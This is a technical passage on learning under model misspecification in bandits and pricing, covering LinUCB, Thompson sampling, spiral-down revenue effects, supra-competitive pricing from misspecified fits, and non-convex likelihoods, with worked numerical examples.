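The problem is harder when the available actions change from round to round, as in contextual bandits. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB can then suffer a large loss from a tiny model error. In a version of their example with ε = 0.01, the true weights are 0.5 and −0.5. During the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one available action per round, and its features alternate between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). The linear part of the reward is 0.005 for the first and −0.005 for the second, but model errors of −0.01 and 0.01 reverse the signs. The learner therefore estimates the weights as −0.5 and 0.5.

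In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and one with features (0, 0). The first is worth about 0.5, but the learner estimates its value as −0.5 and picks the second. If the first half is long enough for the learner to rely on its estimates, a model error of 0.01 adds about 0.5 to the regret in each of these rounds.

Lattimore and colleagues correct LinUCB by widening its range of plausible rewards to allow for the largest shift that errors of size ε could have caused. This works only if ε is known, and they left the unknown case open. Foster and colleagues solved it with a method whose regret is at most of order d√T log T + ε√d·T, where ε can be an average error instead of the largest one. The method runs several copies of a learner, each tuned to a different error level, and learns which to follow. It applies to any sequence of contexts and action sets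 fixed in advance. With K actions and a general class of models, the extra regret from a known error is of order ε√K·T, which is modest when there are few actions.

Not knowing ε is a bigger problem when the learner must identify good actions with confidence. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that a learner with no upper limit on the model error is effectively in the same position as one with no model. This is because, as in the hidden-action problem, if the error could be any size, no amount of data on other actions can rule out that an untried one is the best. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem because they bound the total loss and do not require the learner to certify its choice.

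*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to rewards that drift over time. Within a block of rounds, it treats a fixed linear model as slightly wrong, with an error that reflects the drift. A model that is right at every moment can therefore cause the same difficulties as a wrong one if the learner assumes its weights stay constant.

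*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) allows each context to depend on the previous one and uses Lattimore and colleagues' method as a component. Its stated bound has a misspecification term of order ε√(dT), up to a logarithmic factor. This appears to be a misprint for ε√d·T, the term in the bound for Lattimore and colleagues' method.

### When the penalty disappears

The hidden action is hard to find because the model error is large relative to the differences in reward, once the number of features is taken into account. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between the best action and an inferior one. Zhang, He and colleagues (*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, 2023) show that if the model error ε is below about Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors, a learner can with high probability keep its regret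 to order d²/Δ, however many rounds there are.

The threshold for ranking the best action first is much looser, since a model with an error below Δ/2 always does so. In the hidden-action problem, Δ is 0.48 and ε is 0.05, so the model's error is well below Δ/2. But ε is about ten times Δ/√d, which is only 0.0048. The error is therefore too large for the learner to find the model quickly, even though the model identifies the best action.

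Zhang and colleagues' method is a version of LinUCB that discards most of its data. It uses a round to update the model only if the learner was still uncertain about the action it chose in that round. The effect of model error on the learner's uncertainty can grow with the square root of the number of rounds used to fit the model. The method limits that number to a fixed maximum, so the effect stops growing. Once the remaining prediction error is small enough compared with Δ, the learner always picks the best action.

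They also prove a lower bound. When ε is above a threshold of order Δ/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, regret on some problems grows like ΔT until T is comparable to the number of actions. After that, the features offer little advantage over learning about each action separately.

The new method needs the value of Δ to set its threshold for uncertainty. SupLinUCB, an older method that sorts rounds into several levels of uncertainty, achieves the same order of regret without it, but with larger constants. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in a simulation with 100 actions, 16 features, ε = 0.02 and Δ of about 0.18. The table shows averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

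| Method | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB with all the data | 405 | 4.9 |
| Discarding data, threshold 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| Discarding data, threshold 0.08 | 412 | 22 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |
| LinUCB as corrected by Lattimore and colleagues | 433 | 1.8 |
| Linearity test by Ghosh and colleagues | 832 | 43 |

Discarding data helped only with a suitable threshold. At a threshold of 0.08, the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 567. Ordinary LinUCB also did fairly well, losing only about 0.005 per round by the end. The theorem's constants would require ε to be below roughly 0.00007 in this simulation, about 300 times smaller than the error the method tolerated.

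In a second experiment, the learner had to pick the cat from a pair of images showing a cat and a dog. The researchers controlled the model error by keeping only images whose labels a linear model predicted to within ε. For ε = 0.01, this left 3,791 of 25,000 images. The experiment shows that the method can work with real image features, but the original data were much further from linear than the theory allows. When they raised ε to 0.5, no threshold worked as well as it had with smaller errors.

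The penalty can also disappear if the model is most accurate on the actions closest to optimal. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) introduced the condition described earlier, that the error on each action is at most a fraction ρ of its shortfall. Under this condition, they prove the √T bound for LinUCB, with the only change to the algorithm being a suitable setting for its range of plausible rewards.

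The proof bounds the loss from model error by the regret itself. The model is exact at the best action, so if an action's true reward is r below the best, the model predicts a shortfall of at least (1 − ρ)r. With ρ = 0.5, the true shortfall is at most twice the predicted one. The allowed error shrinks with the shortfall, so the data the learner collects also become more accurate as it moves to better actions. The model need not predict the best reward exactly if the learner can add a constant to all its predictions.

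In pricing, the condition can fail even close to the best price. The earlier example approximated the demand curve e^(−p) by its tangent at p = 1. At a price of 1.10, the tangent understates revenue by 0.00196, but true revenue is only 0.00172 below its maximum, so ρ would have to exceed 1.

The theorem also holds only when ρ is very small. Liu, Yin and Wang describe the limit in their introduction as of order 1/√(log T), but the theorem's condition also divides this by 8d. With 10 features, a million rounds and the other constants set to 1, ρ has to be below about 0.004. They conjecture that a different algorithm could achieve regret of order √T/(1 − ρ), up to logarithmic factors, for any ρ below 1.

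The hidden-action problem limits what such an algorithm could achieve. Its model is exact at the best action and off by at most 0.05 on actions that are 0.48 worse, so the condition holds with ρ of about 0.105. The learner still needs about 500,000 trials on average. For a fixed ρ, the number of actions in the construction can grow exponentially with d, so any bound of order √T that covers these problems must include a factor that grows exponentially with d.

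## Can fitting by likelihood miss the best policy in the class?

Maximum likelihood can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data and a class that contains the best policy. It selects the model whose predictions are closest to the observed rewards, but that model may rank the actions wrongly.

Suppose two actions have true mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The learner has two models, v, which predicts 1.3 and 0.5, and w, which predicts 0.85 and 0.9. The errors of w are 0.15 and 0.1, while v is off by 0.3 on each action, so a learner that fits by likelihood will end up with w, whatever data it collects. But w recommends the second action, which loses 0.2 per round. The policy gap is zero, as in the earlier least-squares example, because v recommends the first action.

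The learner can compare the likelihoods of two models directly, but when the parameters are continuous it may also fail to find the maximum likelihood, which is a separate problem.

### The closest model depends on the data

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model is from the truth. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true process, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. It is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. For normal rewards with variance 1, it equals half the squared error in the predicted mean.

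As independent data accumulate, the model with the highest likelihood converges to the one with the smallest divergence from the process that generated the data. That model's parameters are called the pseudo-true parameters. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on such models, and Halbert White studied the corresponding limit of maximum likelihood estimates in 1982.

In a bandit problem, the learner's choices determine how much weight each action gets in the divergence. Suppose the true means are still 1.0 and 0.8, but v predicts 1.6 and 0.4 and w predicts 0.9 and 1.4.

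| Model | Recommends | Divergence on action 1 | Divergence on action 2 | Average if the data are split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (1.6, 0.4) | Action 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| w (0.9, 1.4) | Action 2 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.0925 |

With equal amounts of data on both actions, w is the pseudo-true model, although it recommends the worse action. If the learner follows w and takes only action 2, v fits the new data better. The pseudo-true model changes from w to v when the share of data from action 1 falls below about 36 per cent.

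### Thompson sampling with two models

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze how this feedback affects Thompson sampling, a popular method of balancing learning with collecting reward. The learner assigns each model a probability, its belief in that model. In each round it draws a model at random according to these beliefs, takes the action that is best under that model, and updates the beliefs with the observed reward.

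The update multiplies the odds of v against w by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to the reward. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a running total of evidence, and likelihood alone determines how it moves. For normal rewards with variance 1, each use of action i changes the log-odds on average by

Dᵢ = (vᵢ − wᵢ)(rᵢ − (vᵢ + wᵢ)/2)

where rᵢ is the true mean reward, and vᵢ and wᵢ are the two predictions. This drift is positive when v's prediction for action i is closer to the truth and negative when w's is.

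If both models recommend the same action, the learner always takes it, so its beliefs don't affect its rewards. If v recommends action 1 and w recommends action 2, the outcome depends on the signs of the two drifts. In the table, action 1 is truly better, by Δ per round.

| Case | Drifts | Beliefs in the long run | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models recommend action 1 | Any | Do not affect actions | 0 |
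| Both models recommend action 2 | Any | Do not affect actions | Δ |
| Uniform dominance | Same sign | Settle on the model that fits both actions better | 0 if that model is v, Δ if it is w |
| Self-confirming | D₁ > 0 > D₂ | Settle on v or w, depending on chance | 0 or Δ |
| Self-defeating | D₁ < 0 < D₂ | Never settle | Δ times the share of rounds spent on action 2 |

Dai and colleagues' table gives zero regret for uniform dominance, but this assumes that the dominant model recommends the better action. In the opening example both drifts are negative, at about −0.034 and −0.04, so the learner settles on w and loses 0.2 per round.

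### Beliefs that never settle

The models with predictions (1.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 1.4) are self-defeating. The drifts are

D₁ = (1.6 − 0.9)(1.0 − 1.25) = −0.175

D₂ = (0.4 − 1.4)(0.8 − 0.9) = +0.1

When the learner believes mostly in v, it usually takes action 1, and the rewards are evidence against v because they average 1.0 where v predicts 1.6. When it believes mostly in w, it usually takes action 2, and the rewards are evidence against w. The log-odds of v fall by about 0.15 per round on average when the belief in v is 0.9, and rise by about 0.07 when it is 0.1.

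Dai and colleagues prove that beliefs then fluctuate forever, with a stable long-run distribution. Under that distribution the log-odds neither rise nor fall on average, which determines how often the learner takes each action. If α is the share of rounds spent on action 1, then −0.175α + 0.1(1 − α) = 0, so α is 0.1/0.275, or about 36 per cent. The learner takes the worse action in the other 64 per cent of rounds, and its regret is about 0.127 per round. A learner that chose by tossing a coin would have regret of only 0.1 per round.

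The problem isn't specific to Thompson sampling, because the drifts depend only on the truth and the models. A learner that always followed the model with the higher likelihood would also take action 1 in about 36 per cent of rounds, since its log-odds would have to balance in the same way. Collecting equal amounts of data on both actions doesn't help either, because w then has the higher likelihood.

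Permanent fluctuation becomes less likely as the number of models grows. Beliefs can keep fluctuating among all M models only if some mixture of the actions chosen under those models makes the average drifts cancel. If the drifts come at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, Dai and colleagues show that such a mixture exists with probability 2^(1−M), or about 0.2 per cent for ten models. With that many models, beliefs usually concentrate on one model or a smaller group, but the actions chosen under the remaining models need not be the best.

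### Beliefs that settle on the wrong model

Now let v predict 1.0 and 0.5, and w predict 0.6 and 0.8. Each model is exactly right about the action it recommends and wrong about the other. The drifts are

D₁ = (1.0 − 0.6)(1.0 − 0.8) = +0.08

D₂ = (0.5 − 0.8)(0.8 − 0.65) = −0.045

A learner that comes to believe w takes action 2 and receives rewards that average 0.8, as w predicts. The error in w concerns action 1, which the learner now almost never takes. The learner loses 0.2 per round indefinitely, although its model fits nearly all its data perfectly. Economists call this kind of outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is best according to the learner's model, and the model is the one in the class that best fits the data from that action.

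Noise in the early rewards determines whether the learner ends with v or w. The average drift is zero when the belief in v is 0.36. Above that, the evidence tends to raise the belief, and below it, to lower it. A learner that starts at 0.5 is on the right side, but the first few rewards can easily push it below 0.36. Treating the log-odds as a continuous random process gives a probability of about 64 per cent that the learner ends with v and 36 per cent that it ends with w.

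The probability of ending with v depends on the starting belief, as the main theorem in Dai and colleagues' paper states. An appendix to the paper instead gives this probability as −D₂/(D₁ − D₂), which is 0.36 here, but that ratio is the tipping point.

More balanced data would solve this problem, but not the self-defeating one. If more than 36 per cent of the data came from action 1, v would have the higher likelihood and the learner would choose correctly. Exploration whose share of the data shrinks to zero is not enough, unless the learner gives the rare observations more weight.

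### A seller who keeps changing prices

Dai and colleagues apply their classification to a seller who knows that demand falls linearly with price but is wrong about the slope. Suppose true demand at price p is 10 − p plus noise of variance 1. The best price is 5, which earns 25 per round. The seller considers two models, 8 − p/2 and 5 − p/2, both of which understate how much customers respond to price. The optimal price is 8 under the first model and 5 under the second, so the class contains the best policy.

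At a price of 5, average sales are 5. The model that recommends charging 8 predicts 5.5 and the model that recommends charging 5 predicts 2.5, so the data favour the first. At a price of 8, average sales are 2 and the models predict 4 and 1, so the data favour the second. The evidence for the first model drifts by +3 per round at the low price and −1.5 at the high one, and these drifts balance when the seller charges 8 in two-thirds of rounds. Each of those rounds earns 16 instead of 25, so the average loss over all rounds is 6 per round, or 24 per cent of the possible revenue.

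Demand is constant here, and the prices change only because of the seller's method, though someone watching them might conclude that demand kept changing. Yaw Nyarko described cycles of this kind in 1991. If the seller instead overstates how strongly demand responds to price, these cycles can't occur in this two-model setting, and the seller eventually settles on one price, which may be the wrong one.

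### The spiral-down effect

In airline pricing, this feedback can steadily reduce revenue. An airline often sells some seats cheaply and protects others for customers who will pay a higher fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies an airline that uses its past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to protect. The airline overlooks that some customers who would pay the high fare buy a cheap ticket if they can.

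Suppose a plane has 100 seats and 60 customers would pay $300. Tickets at $100 always sell out, and these 60 customers buy half of them. For each flight, the airline reserves as many seats for the $300 fare as it sold at that fare on the previous flight.

| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $100 | Sold at $300 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | $16,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $15,000 |
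| 3 | 30 | 70 | 25 | $14,500 |
| Long run | 20 | 80 | 20 | $14,000 |

When the airline sells few high-fare tickets, it protects fewer seats for them, which makes more cheap tickets available and reduces high-fare sales further. In the long run it protects 20 seats and sells exactly 20 at the high fare, so its estimate looks correct. If it had protected every seat, it would have sold 60 tickets at $300 and earned $18,000.

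According to Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang's *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (2019), the result holds for a broad class of statistical methods, and revenue falls to the worst possible values. A better estimator would not help an airline whose model of its customers is wrong in the same way.

### Firms that leave out their rivals' prices

A similar mistake can raise prices above the competitive level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that each fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that would maximise profit under that line. The line leaves out rivals' prices, which also affect each firm's sales.

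In one example, two firms with no costs each sell 1 − p + p′/2, where p is the firm's own price and p′ is its rival's. At the competitive price of 2/3, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.444 per round. If they colluded, each would charge 1 and earn 0.5.

If the two prices vary independently, the line a firm fits has the correct slope of −1. If they rise and fall together, each time the firm raises its price, its rival does too, which sends some customers back to the firm. The firm's sales then appear to follow 1 − p/2, so it underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. The best price under that line is 1, which is also the price the firms would choose if they colluded.

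In Baek and colleagues' model, the firms' prices can become correlated even though the firms first choose them at random and independently. Once the firms start following their fitted lines, both raise their prices if they started at similar prices below the competitive level, and this shared movement creates the correlation. For two firms, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages provably lead to prices above the competitive level. If the starting averages are identical and below the competitive price, the initial variation is small and the run is long enough, prices approach the collusive level. In simulations that started at 0.66, just below the competitive price, roughly a quarter of runs stayed near the competitive price and most of the others moved close to the collusive price.

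These firms have regret even though they earn more than they would under competition. When the rival charges 1, a firm's best reply is to charge 0.75, which earns 0.5625 instead of 0.5. The line 1.5 − p is in the firm's class, and a firm using it would choose this price. Holding the rival's price fixed, each firm therefore earns 0.0625 less per round than it could because of its fitting method, while customers pay higher prices.

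In simulations that Baek and colleagues calibrated to the Greater Boston rental market, prices also rose above the competitive benchmark for a broad range of starting conditions. These simulations allowed for different products and nonlinear demand, so the result does not depend on the simple example.

### When a wrong line finds the right price

Besbes and Zeevi show that the same cycle of estimation and pricing can correct a model's errors. Their seller faces an unknown demand curve and models it as a straight line. In each stage, the seller charges its current estimate of the optimal price for a number of rounds, then a slightly different price for the same number of rounds. It then fits a new line to the data from that stage alone and moves to the best price under that line.

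The best price for the earlier demand curve e^(−p) is 1. Without noise, a line fitted to demand at two very close prices matches the level and slope of demand at the current price. The best price under this line is halfway between the current price and 1. A seller who starts at 3 moves to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, and so on.

The method works for other demand curves because of how the fitted line relates to revenue. Let λ(p) be expected demand at price p, −b its slope there, and R′(p) the slope of true revenue, which is λ(p) − bp. The best price under the fitted line is

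next price = p/2 + λ(p)/(2b) = p + R′(p)/(2b)

The seller therefore raises the price when true revenue increases with price and lowers it when true revenue decreases with price. The price can stop changing only where the slope of true revenue is zero, which Besbes and Zeevi assume happens only at the best price.

The steps could still overshoot, so the proof needs a limit on the curvature of the demand curve λ. The quantity λ|λ″|/(2(λ′)²) must stay below 1 at all allowed prices. It is 0 for straight lines and 1/2 for exponential curves. For a logistic curve, the condition holds if the chance of a sale is below 3/4 at all of those prices.

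When demand is noisy, the seller needs longer stages to measure the slope as the two prices get closer together. Besbes and Zeevi prove that, with suitable stage lengths and price gaps, regret against the true optimum is at most of order (log T)²√T. Even a seller who knows that demand is linear cannot generally do better than order √T, so using the wrong model increases the growth rate of regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

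They also tested a version that uses all past data, on 500 random demand curves each of linear, exponential and logistic form. In one setting, after 1,000 rounds, it had earned an average of 95 per cent of the maximum revenue on the linear and logistic curves and 96 per cent on the exponential ones.

### What the good outcome depends on

The straight line succeeds because it is flexible enough to match demand near the current price and the data come from there. If either condition fails, the fit can lead to the wrong price. The table shows three ways to fit the noiseless demand curve e^(−p).

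| Model and data | Long-run price | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Free level and slope, data from around the current price | 1.00 | 0% |
| Free level and slope, data always from prices of 2 and 3 | 1.79 | 19% |
| Demand at a price of zero fixed at 1, only the slope free | 0.69 | 6% |

In the second row, the line fits demand perfectly at prices 2 and 3, but data from those prices provide little information about demand near 1. Besbes and Zeevi point out that some methods designed for correct models have this weakness because they always experiment at the same prices.

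In the third row, the fixed value is correct, since everyone buys when the product is free. The class also contains a line, 1 − p/2, that leads to the best price. But the seller picks the line that matches sales at its current price, and a line with only one free parameter can't also match the slope of demand there. The seller stops at a price where half the customers buy. With other demand curves or fixed values, the price can swing back and forth indefinitely.

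Old data can have a similar effect. In a simulation with demand e^(−p/2), the best price was 2. A seller who started at 4.5 and kept all past data most often had an estimate of about 2.75 after 10,000 rounds. A seller who used only the latest stage ended up near 2, with more variation between runs. So the good results for pooled data above can depend on the starting price.

The learner fails in the two-action examples because each model ties its prediction for one action to a particular prediction for the other. The learner must choose between v and w, so it cannot combine v's accurate prediction for one action with w's accurate prediction for the other. If it estimated each mean separately and kept trying both actions, it would eventually learn that action 1 is better. The airline has a related problem, because its model has no term for the effect of cheap tickets on high-fare sales.

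The line is flexible enough for the firms in Baek and colleagues' paper, but the firms' prices move together with something the model leaves out. According to Baek and colleagues' review of two other 2026 papers, prices do converge to the competitive level if firms keep making independent random changes to them. The price variation must therefore be unrelated to the other influences on demand and stay close to the current price.

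### Random price shocks

Contextual pricing makes this harder to achieve because the seller sets prices according to the features. If the model gets the effect of the features wrong, its errors can be correlated with the price. Nambiar and colleagues show that a standard regression can then misestimate how customers respond to price.

Suppose demand at price p is 10 − p on ordinary days and 14 − p on busy days, and the seller's model does not distinguish between them. A manager who expects the busy days charges 6 on those days and 4 on the others. Sales are then 8 on busy days and 6 on ordinary days, so a regression of sales on price has a positive slope, as if a higher price made customers buy more.

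Nambiar and colleagues solve this by adding a random shock to each price. If the seller tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 0.5, average sales are 6.5 after an increase and 7.5 after a decrease. The two prices differ by 1 on average, so the estimated slope is −1, which is correct. The coin toss is independent of whether the day is busy, so the effect of busy days averages out.

Their method first estimates the slope from the shocks alone, then fits the effect of the features with that slope held fixed. The size of the shock in round t is proportional to t^(−1/4), which keeps the total regret from the shocks to order √T while still providing enough information about the slope. Xu and Wang also perturb prices, and their regret proof relies on these perturbations.

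The theory assumes that demand is linear in price but may depend on the features in any bounded way, while the seller's model is linear in both. If the features are drawn independently, regret against the best linear model is at most of order (d + 1)√T. If the seller must choose from a fixed list of prices, or the features don't come from a fixed distribution, the bound grows as T^(2/3).

In a simulation with one feature x, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, expected demand at price p was 1/(2(x + 1.03)) + 1 − 0.9p. Nambiar and colleagues compared their method with two others. One fitted everything in a single regression and charged the best price under the fit, and the other added random shocks to the price but still used a single regression. Over 5,000 rounds, both alternatives had regret that grew linearly even against the best linear model, and their estimates moved away from its parameters.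 The seller therefore had to use the shocks separately to estimate the slope, as well as add them to the price.

In simulations based on three years of data from a chain of department stores, the method earned 8 to 20 per cent more on average than competing methods that ignored the correlation.

The shocks remove the loss from choosing the wrong model within the class, but they don't remove the policy gap. In the one-feature simulation, the true optimum earns about 2.0 per round, and the best linear model earns about 0.5 less.

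## What goes wrong when the likelihood is not convex?

In the examples so far, we assumed that the learner finds the model with the highest likelihood. When the parameters are continuous, the learner has to search for this model, and the search may stop at a worse fit unless the negative log-likelihood is convex.

### Two models of a buyer's valuation

A customer's valuation y is the most that the customer would pay. Xu and Wang discuss two models of it, which both use the product's features x, two parameter vectors θ and η, and random noise N whose distribution the seller knows:

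- Model A: y = x·θ + (x·η)N
- Model B: y = (x·θ + N)/(x·η)

In both models, x·η is positive. In Model A, x·θ is the typical valuation and x·η is the scale, which determines how widely valuations vary. In Model B, the typical valuation is x·θ/(x·η) and the scale is 1/(x·η).

The customer buys if y is at least the price p. Writing S(w) for the probability that N is at least w, the chance of a sale is

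- Model A: S((p − x·θ)/(x·η))
- Model B: S(p(x·η) − x·θ)

Suppose a product has a typical valuation of 10 and a scale of 2, and the seller charges 8. In Model A, x·θ is 10 and x·η is 2. In Model B, x·θ is 5 and x·η is 0.5. Both formulas give S(−1). For logistic noise, S(w) = 1/(1 + e^w), so S(−1) is 73 per cent.

### Why one likelihood is convex and the other is not

Let w be the number inside S. The negative log-likelihood is −log S(w) for a sale and −log(1 − S(w)) for a refusal. Xu and Wang assume log-concave noise, meaning here that log S and log(1 − S) are concave, as they are for normal and logistic noise. Both losses are then convex in w.

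The learner adjusts the parameters, however, and w depends on them. If ℓ(w) is the loss and one parameter changes, the second derivative of the loss is

ℓ″(w)(w′)² + ℓ′(w)w″

where w′ and w″ are the derivatives of w with respect to that parameter. In Model B, w is linear in θ and η, so w″ is zero and the remaining term cannot be negative. The same holds when several parameters change together along a straight line, so the loss is convex.

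In Model A, w is the ratio (p − μ)/σ. If the noise is logistic and a sale occurs at a price one scale unit below the typical valuation μ, then w = −1. With respect to the scale σ, the first term is 0.197/σ² and the second is 0.269 × (−2/σ²) = −0.538/σ². Their sum is about −0.34/σ², so the loss curves downwards there.

We can also see without calculus that the loss is not convex in the scale. For a sale at 8 with a typical valuation of 10, the loss is 0.127 if the scale is 1, 0.313 if it is 2 and 0.414 if it is 3. If the loss were convex, its value at scale 2 would be at most the average of the other two, which is 0.271.

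### When a change of coordinates removes the problem

A non-convex loss can still have a single minimum. If every product has the same features, Model A has only two quantities to estimate, μ and σ. Model B also has two, u = x·θ and β = x·η. Setting β = 1/σ and u = μ/σ gives the same chances of a sale, so the two models are the same family in different coordinates.

A smooth, reversible change of coordinates can alter the curvature of the loss, but it cannot create a local minimum that isn't global. At any minimum the slope is zero in every direction, and by the chain rule a point with zero slope in one set of coordinates has zero slope in the other. The loss is convex in Model B's coordinates, so every point with zero slope is a global minimum. Those points are therefore global minima in Model A's coordinates too, despite the negative second derivative.

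This also works when features vary, as long as the seller knows the products' relative scales. If the scale is σr(x) with r(x) known, then w = (p − x·θ)/(σr(x)) is linear in 1/σ and θ/σ.

In general the seller doesn't know the relative scales, and the two models are then different families. Suppose three products have a feature z equal to 0, 1 and 2, and their scales in Model A are 1, 2 and 3. In Model B the reciprocal of the scale must be linear in z. A line through the first two reciprocals, 1 and 0.5, gives 0 for the third product, but the correct value is 0.33.

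### Searches that stall on a plateau

Even when there is a single minimum, the choice of coordinates affects how fast a search reaches it. Suppose the seller knows that the typical valuation is 10 but has to estimate the scale, whose true value is 1. Half the prices are 8 and half are 12, and there is enough data that noise doesn't matter. The seller runs gradient descent from a scale of 100 with a step size of 1.

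At that scale, the model gives every sale a chance close to one half, and small changes in the scale barely change the average loss, whose slope is only 0.000075. The search takes about 450,000 steps to get within 1 per cent of the true scale. A search that stops when the slope falls below 0.0001 would stop immediately. If the seller adjusts β = 1/σ instead, the slope at the same starting model is 0.75 and the search takes seven steps.

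*The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model* (Freeman, Keele and colleagues, 2015) reports this kind of failure in a model that social scientists use for yes-or-no answers. The probability depends on a ratio with a varying scale, as in Model A, but here the scale is the exponential of a weighted sum. Freeman and colleagues generated 1,000 observations from the model itself, so the model was correct. They then searched for its five parameters from 1,000 random starting points using BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from slopes.

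About 70 per cent of the searches ended far from the true parameters. In an ordinary probit model, which has a fixed scale, all 1,000 searches succeeded. Many of the failed searches ended at scales so large that most predicted probabilities were close to one half. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse fit to keep exploring, did much better, and only 41 of its 1,000 runs ended at a lower likelihood than the true parameters.

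Freeman and colleagues then changed the coordinates. On another simulated dataset, they recentred the variables that determine the scale by subtracting 0.5, so that these took both positive and negative values. They adjusted the other coefficients to keep the model the same, and converted the starting points in the same way. Only three of 1,000 BFGS searches then ended with a lower likelihood than that of the true parameters. This is strong evidence that the original coordinates caused most of the failures on that dataset, but it comes from one dataset, and they do not claim that recentring always works.

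### False minima in Model A

Model A can also have false minima when contexts vary. Suppose a seller offers two products separately and as a bundle, and the features record which products a package contains. In Model A, the scale for the bundle must equal the sum of the two products' scales. Suppose the true scales are 1 for each product and 10 for the bundle, so the model is wrong. The seller knows the typical valuations and has so much data on the bundle that the two products' fitted scales must add up to 10.

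Of the remaining data, 60 per cent are for the first product and 40 per cent for the second, at prices 2 above and 2 below the typical valuation. The table shows the average loss on these data with logistic noise.

| Scale of first product | Scale of second product | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.465 |
| 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.562 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.515 |

There is one minimum near the first row and another near the last. A search that starts with the first scale above about 5.6 moves towards the last row, although the first row fits better. A problem made of 20 separate pairs of products like this one has two minima for each pair, so it has 2²⁰ minima in total, which is more than a million.

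Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, combine small problems in a similar way. Their neuron passes a weighted sum of d inputs through the logistic function, and the learner minimises the squared error. They prove that n examples can produce (n/d)^d local minima, with n/d rounded down, so ten examples with two inputs each can produce 25.

Two examples with one input each can give a neuron's total error two local minima. The first example has an input of 10 and a target of 0.55, which a weight of 0.02 fits exactly. The second has an input of 0.7 and a target of 0.25, which requires a weight of −1.57. At −1.57, the neuron's output for the first example is almost zero and barely changes with the weight. The first example therefore adds a large error there but almost no slope, so the total error still has a local minimum near −1.57. The total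 error is about 0.30 at this minimum and 0.06 at the better one, near a weight of 0.01.

These minima depend on both the loss and the data. Auer and colleagues prove that there are no false minima if some set of weights fits every example exactly. Replacing squared error with log loss makes the problem convex even when no weights fit exactly. Their theorem requires a bounded loss, so it does not cover Model A, whose loss can grow without limit as the scale shrinks. In the bundle example, though, the plateau at large scales has the same effect as the flat parts of the squared error.

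### When false minima matter

Auer and colleagues constructed their examples for the proof and left open whether natural data could produce so many minima. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) studies the same neuron and squared error with random data from a correct model. The outcomes are 0 or 1, so no weights fit them exactly. Once the number of observations n exceeds a constant times d log d, the region searched has only one local minimum, with high probability. Gradient descent approaches it quickly from any starting point within a given distance of the true weights, and the estimate differs from those weights by at most a constant times √(d log n/n).

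The result depends on the data being random and varied. It is not enough that a good fit exists. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) constructs data for a neuron that outputs its weighted sum when positive and zero otherwise. Each weight has one good and one bad minimum, so d weights give 2^d combinations. The paper shows that a nearly perfect fit exists, but that the chance of reaching it from a random start shrinks exponentially with d. If each weight independently had an even chance of reaching its good minimum, about one start in a million would succeed with 20 weights.

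Even many false minima would do little harm if most were nearly as good as the best minimum, or if a search rarely ended in one. Xu and Wang don't establish whether either condition holds for Model A. The theorem by Mei and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it concerns a single weighted sum and Model A has a ratio of two such sums.

### Three reasons for a bad estimate

An estimate can be bad because the search stopped early, because the data are noisy, or because the model is wrong.

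| Cause | More data | A better search |
|---|---|---|
| The search stopped early | May leave the problem in place | Finds a higher likelihood |
| The data are noisy | Usually reduces the error | Does not help |
| The model is wrong | Leads to the pseudo-true parameters | Does not correct the model |

In a simulation with a correct model, the researcher knows the true parameters and can distinguish the first two causes. The maximum likelihood is at least as high as the likelihood of the true parameters, so if an estimate has a lower likelihood than the true parameters, the search must have missed the maximum. In the first experiment by Freeman and colleagues, more than 600 of the 1,000 BFGS searches ended with a log-likelihood at least 224 below that of the true parameters, which noise cannot explain. Nearly 300 ended slightly above it, as expected from a successful search on noisy data.

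The best estimate can be quite noisy even when the search finds it. In the example with prices of 8 and 12, the best estimate of the scale is typically off by about 15 per cent after 100 rounds. If the seller always charges 8, more rounds do not help, because different parameters can give the same chance of a sale at that price. A typical valuation of 10 with a scale of 2 gives the same chance as a typical valuation of 9 with a scale of 1, but the best price is about 7.85 in the first case and 7.18 in the second. Model B has this problem too, although its likelihood is convex.

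Xu and Wang suggest that non-convexity might explain why the likelihood method did badly in their simulation, where Model A was correct. They don't compare the likelihoods of the method's estimates with that of the true parameters, so the method may have done badly because its search failed to find the maximum of the likelihood.

### How much regret does Model A require?

Xu and Wang left open the minimax regret of Model A, the lowest worst-case regret any method can guarantee. As of late 2026, no paper appears to have settled it.

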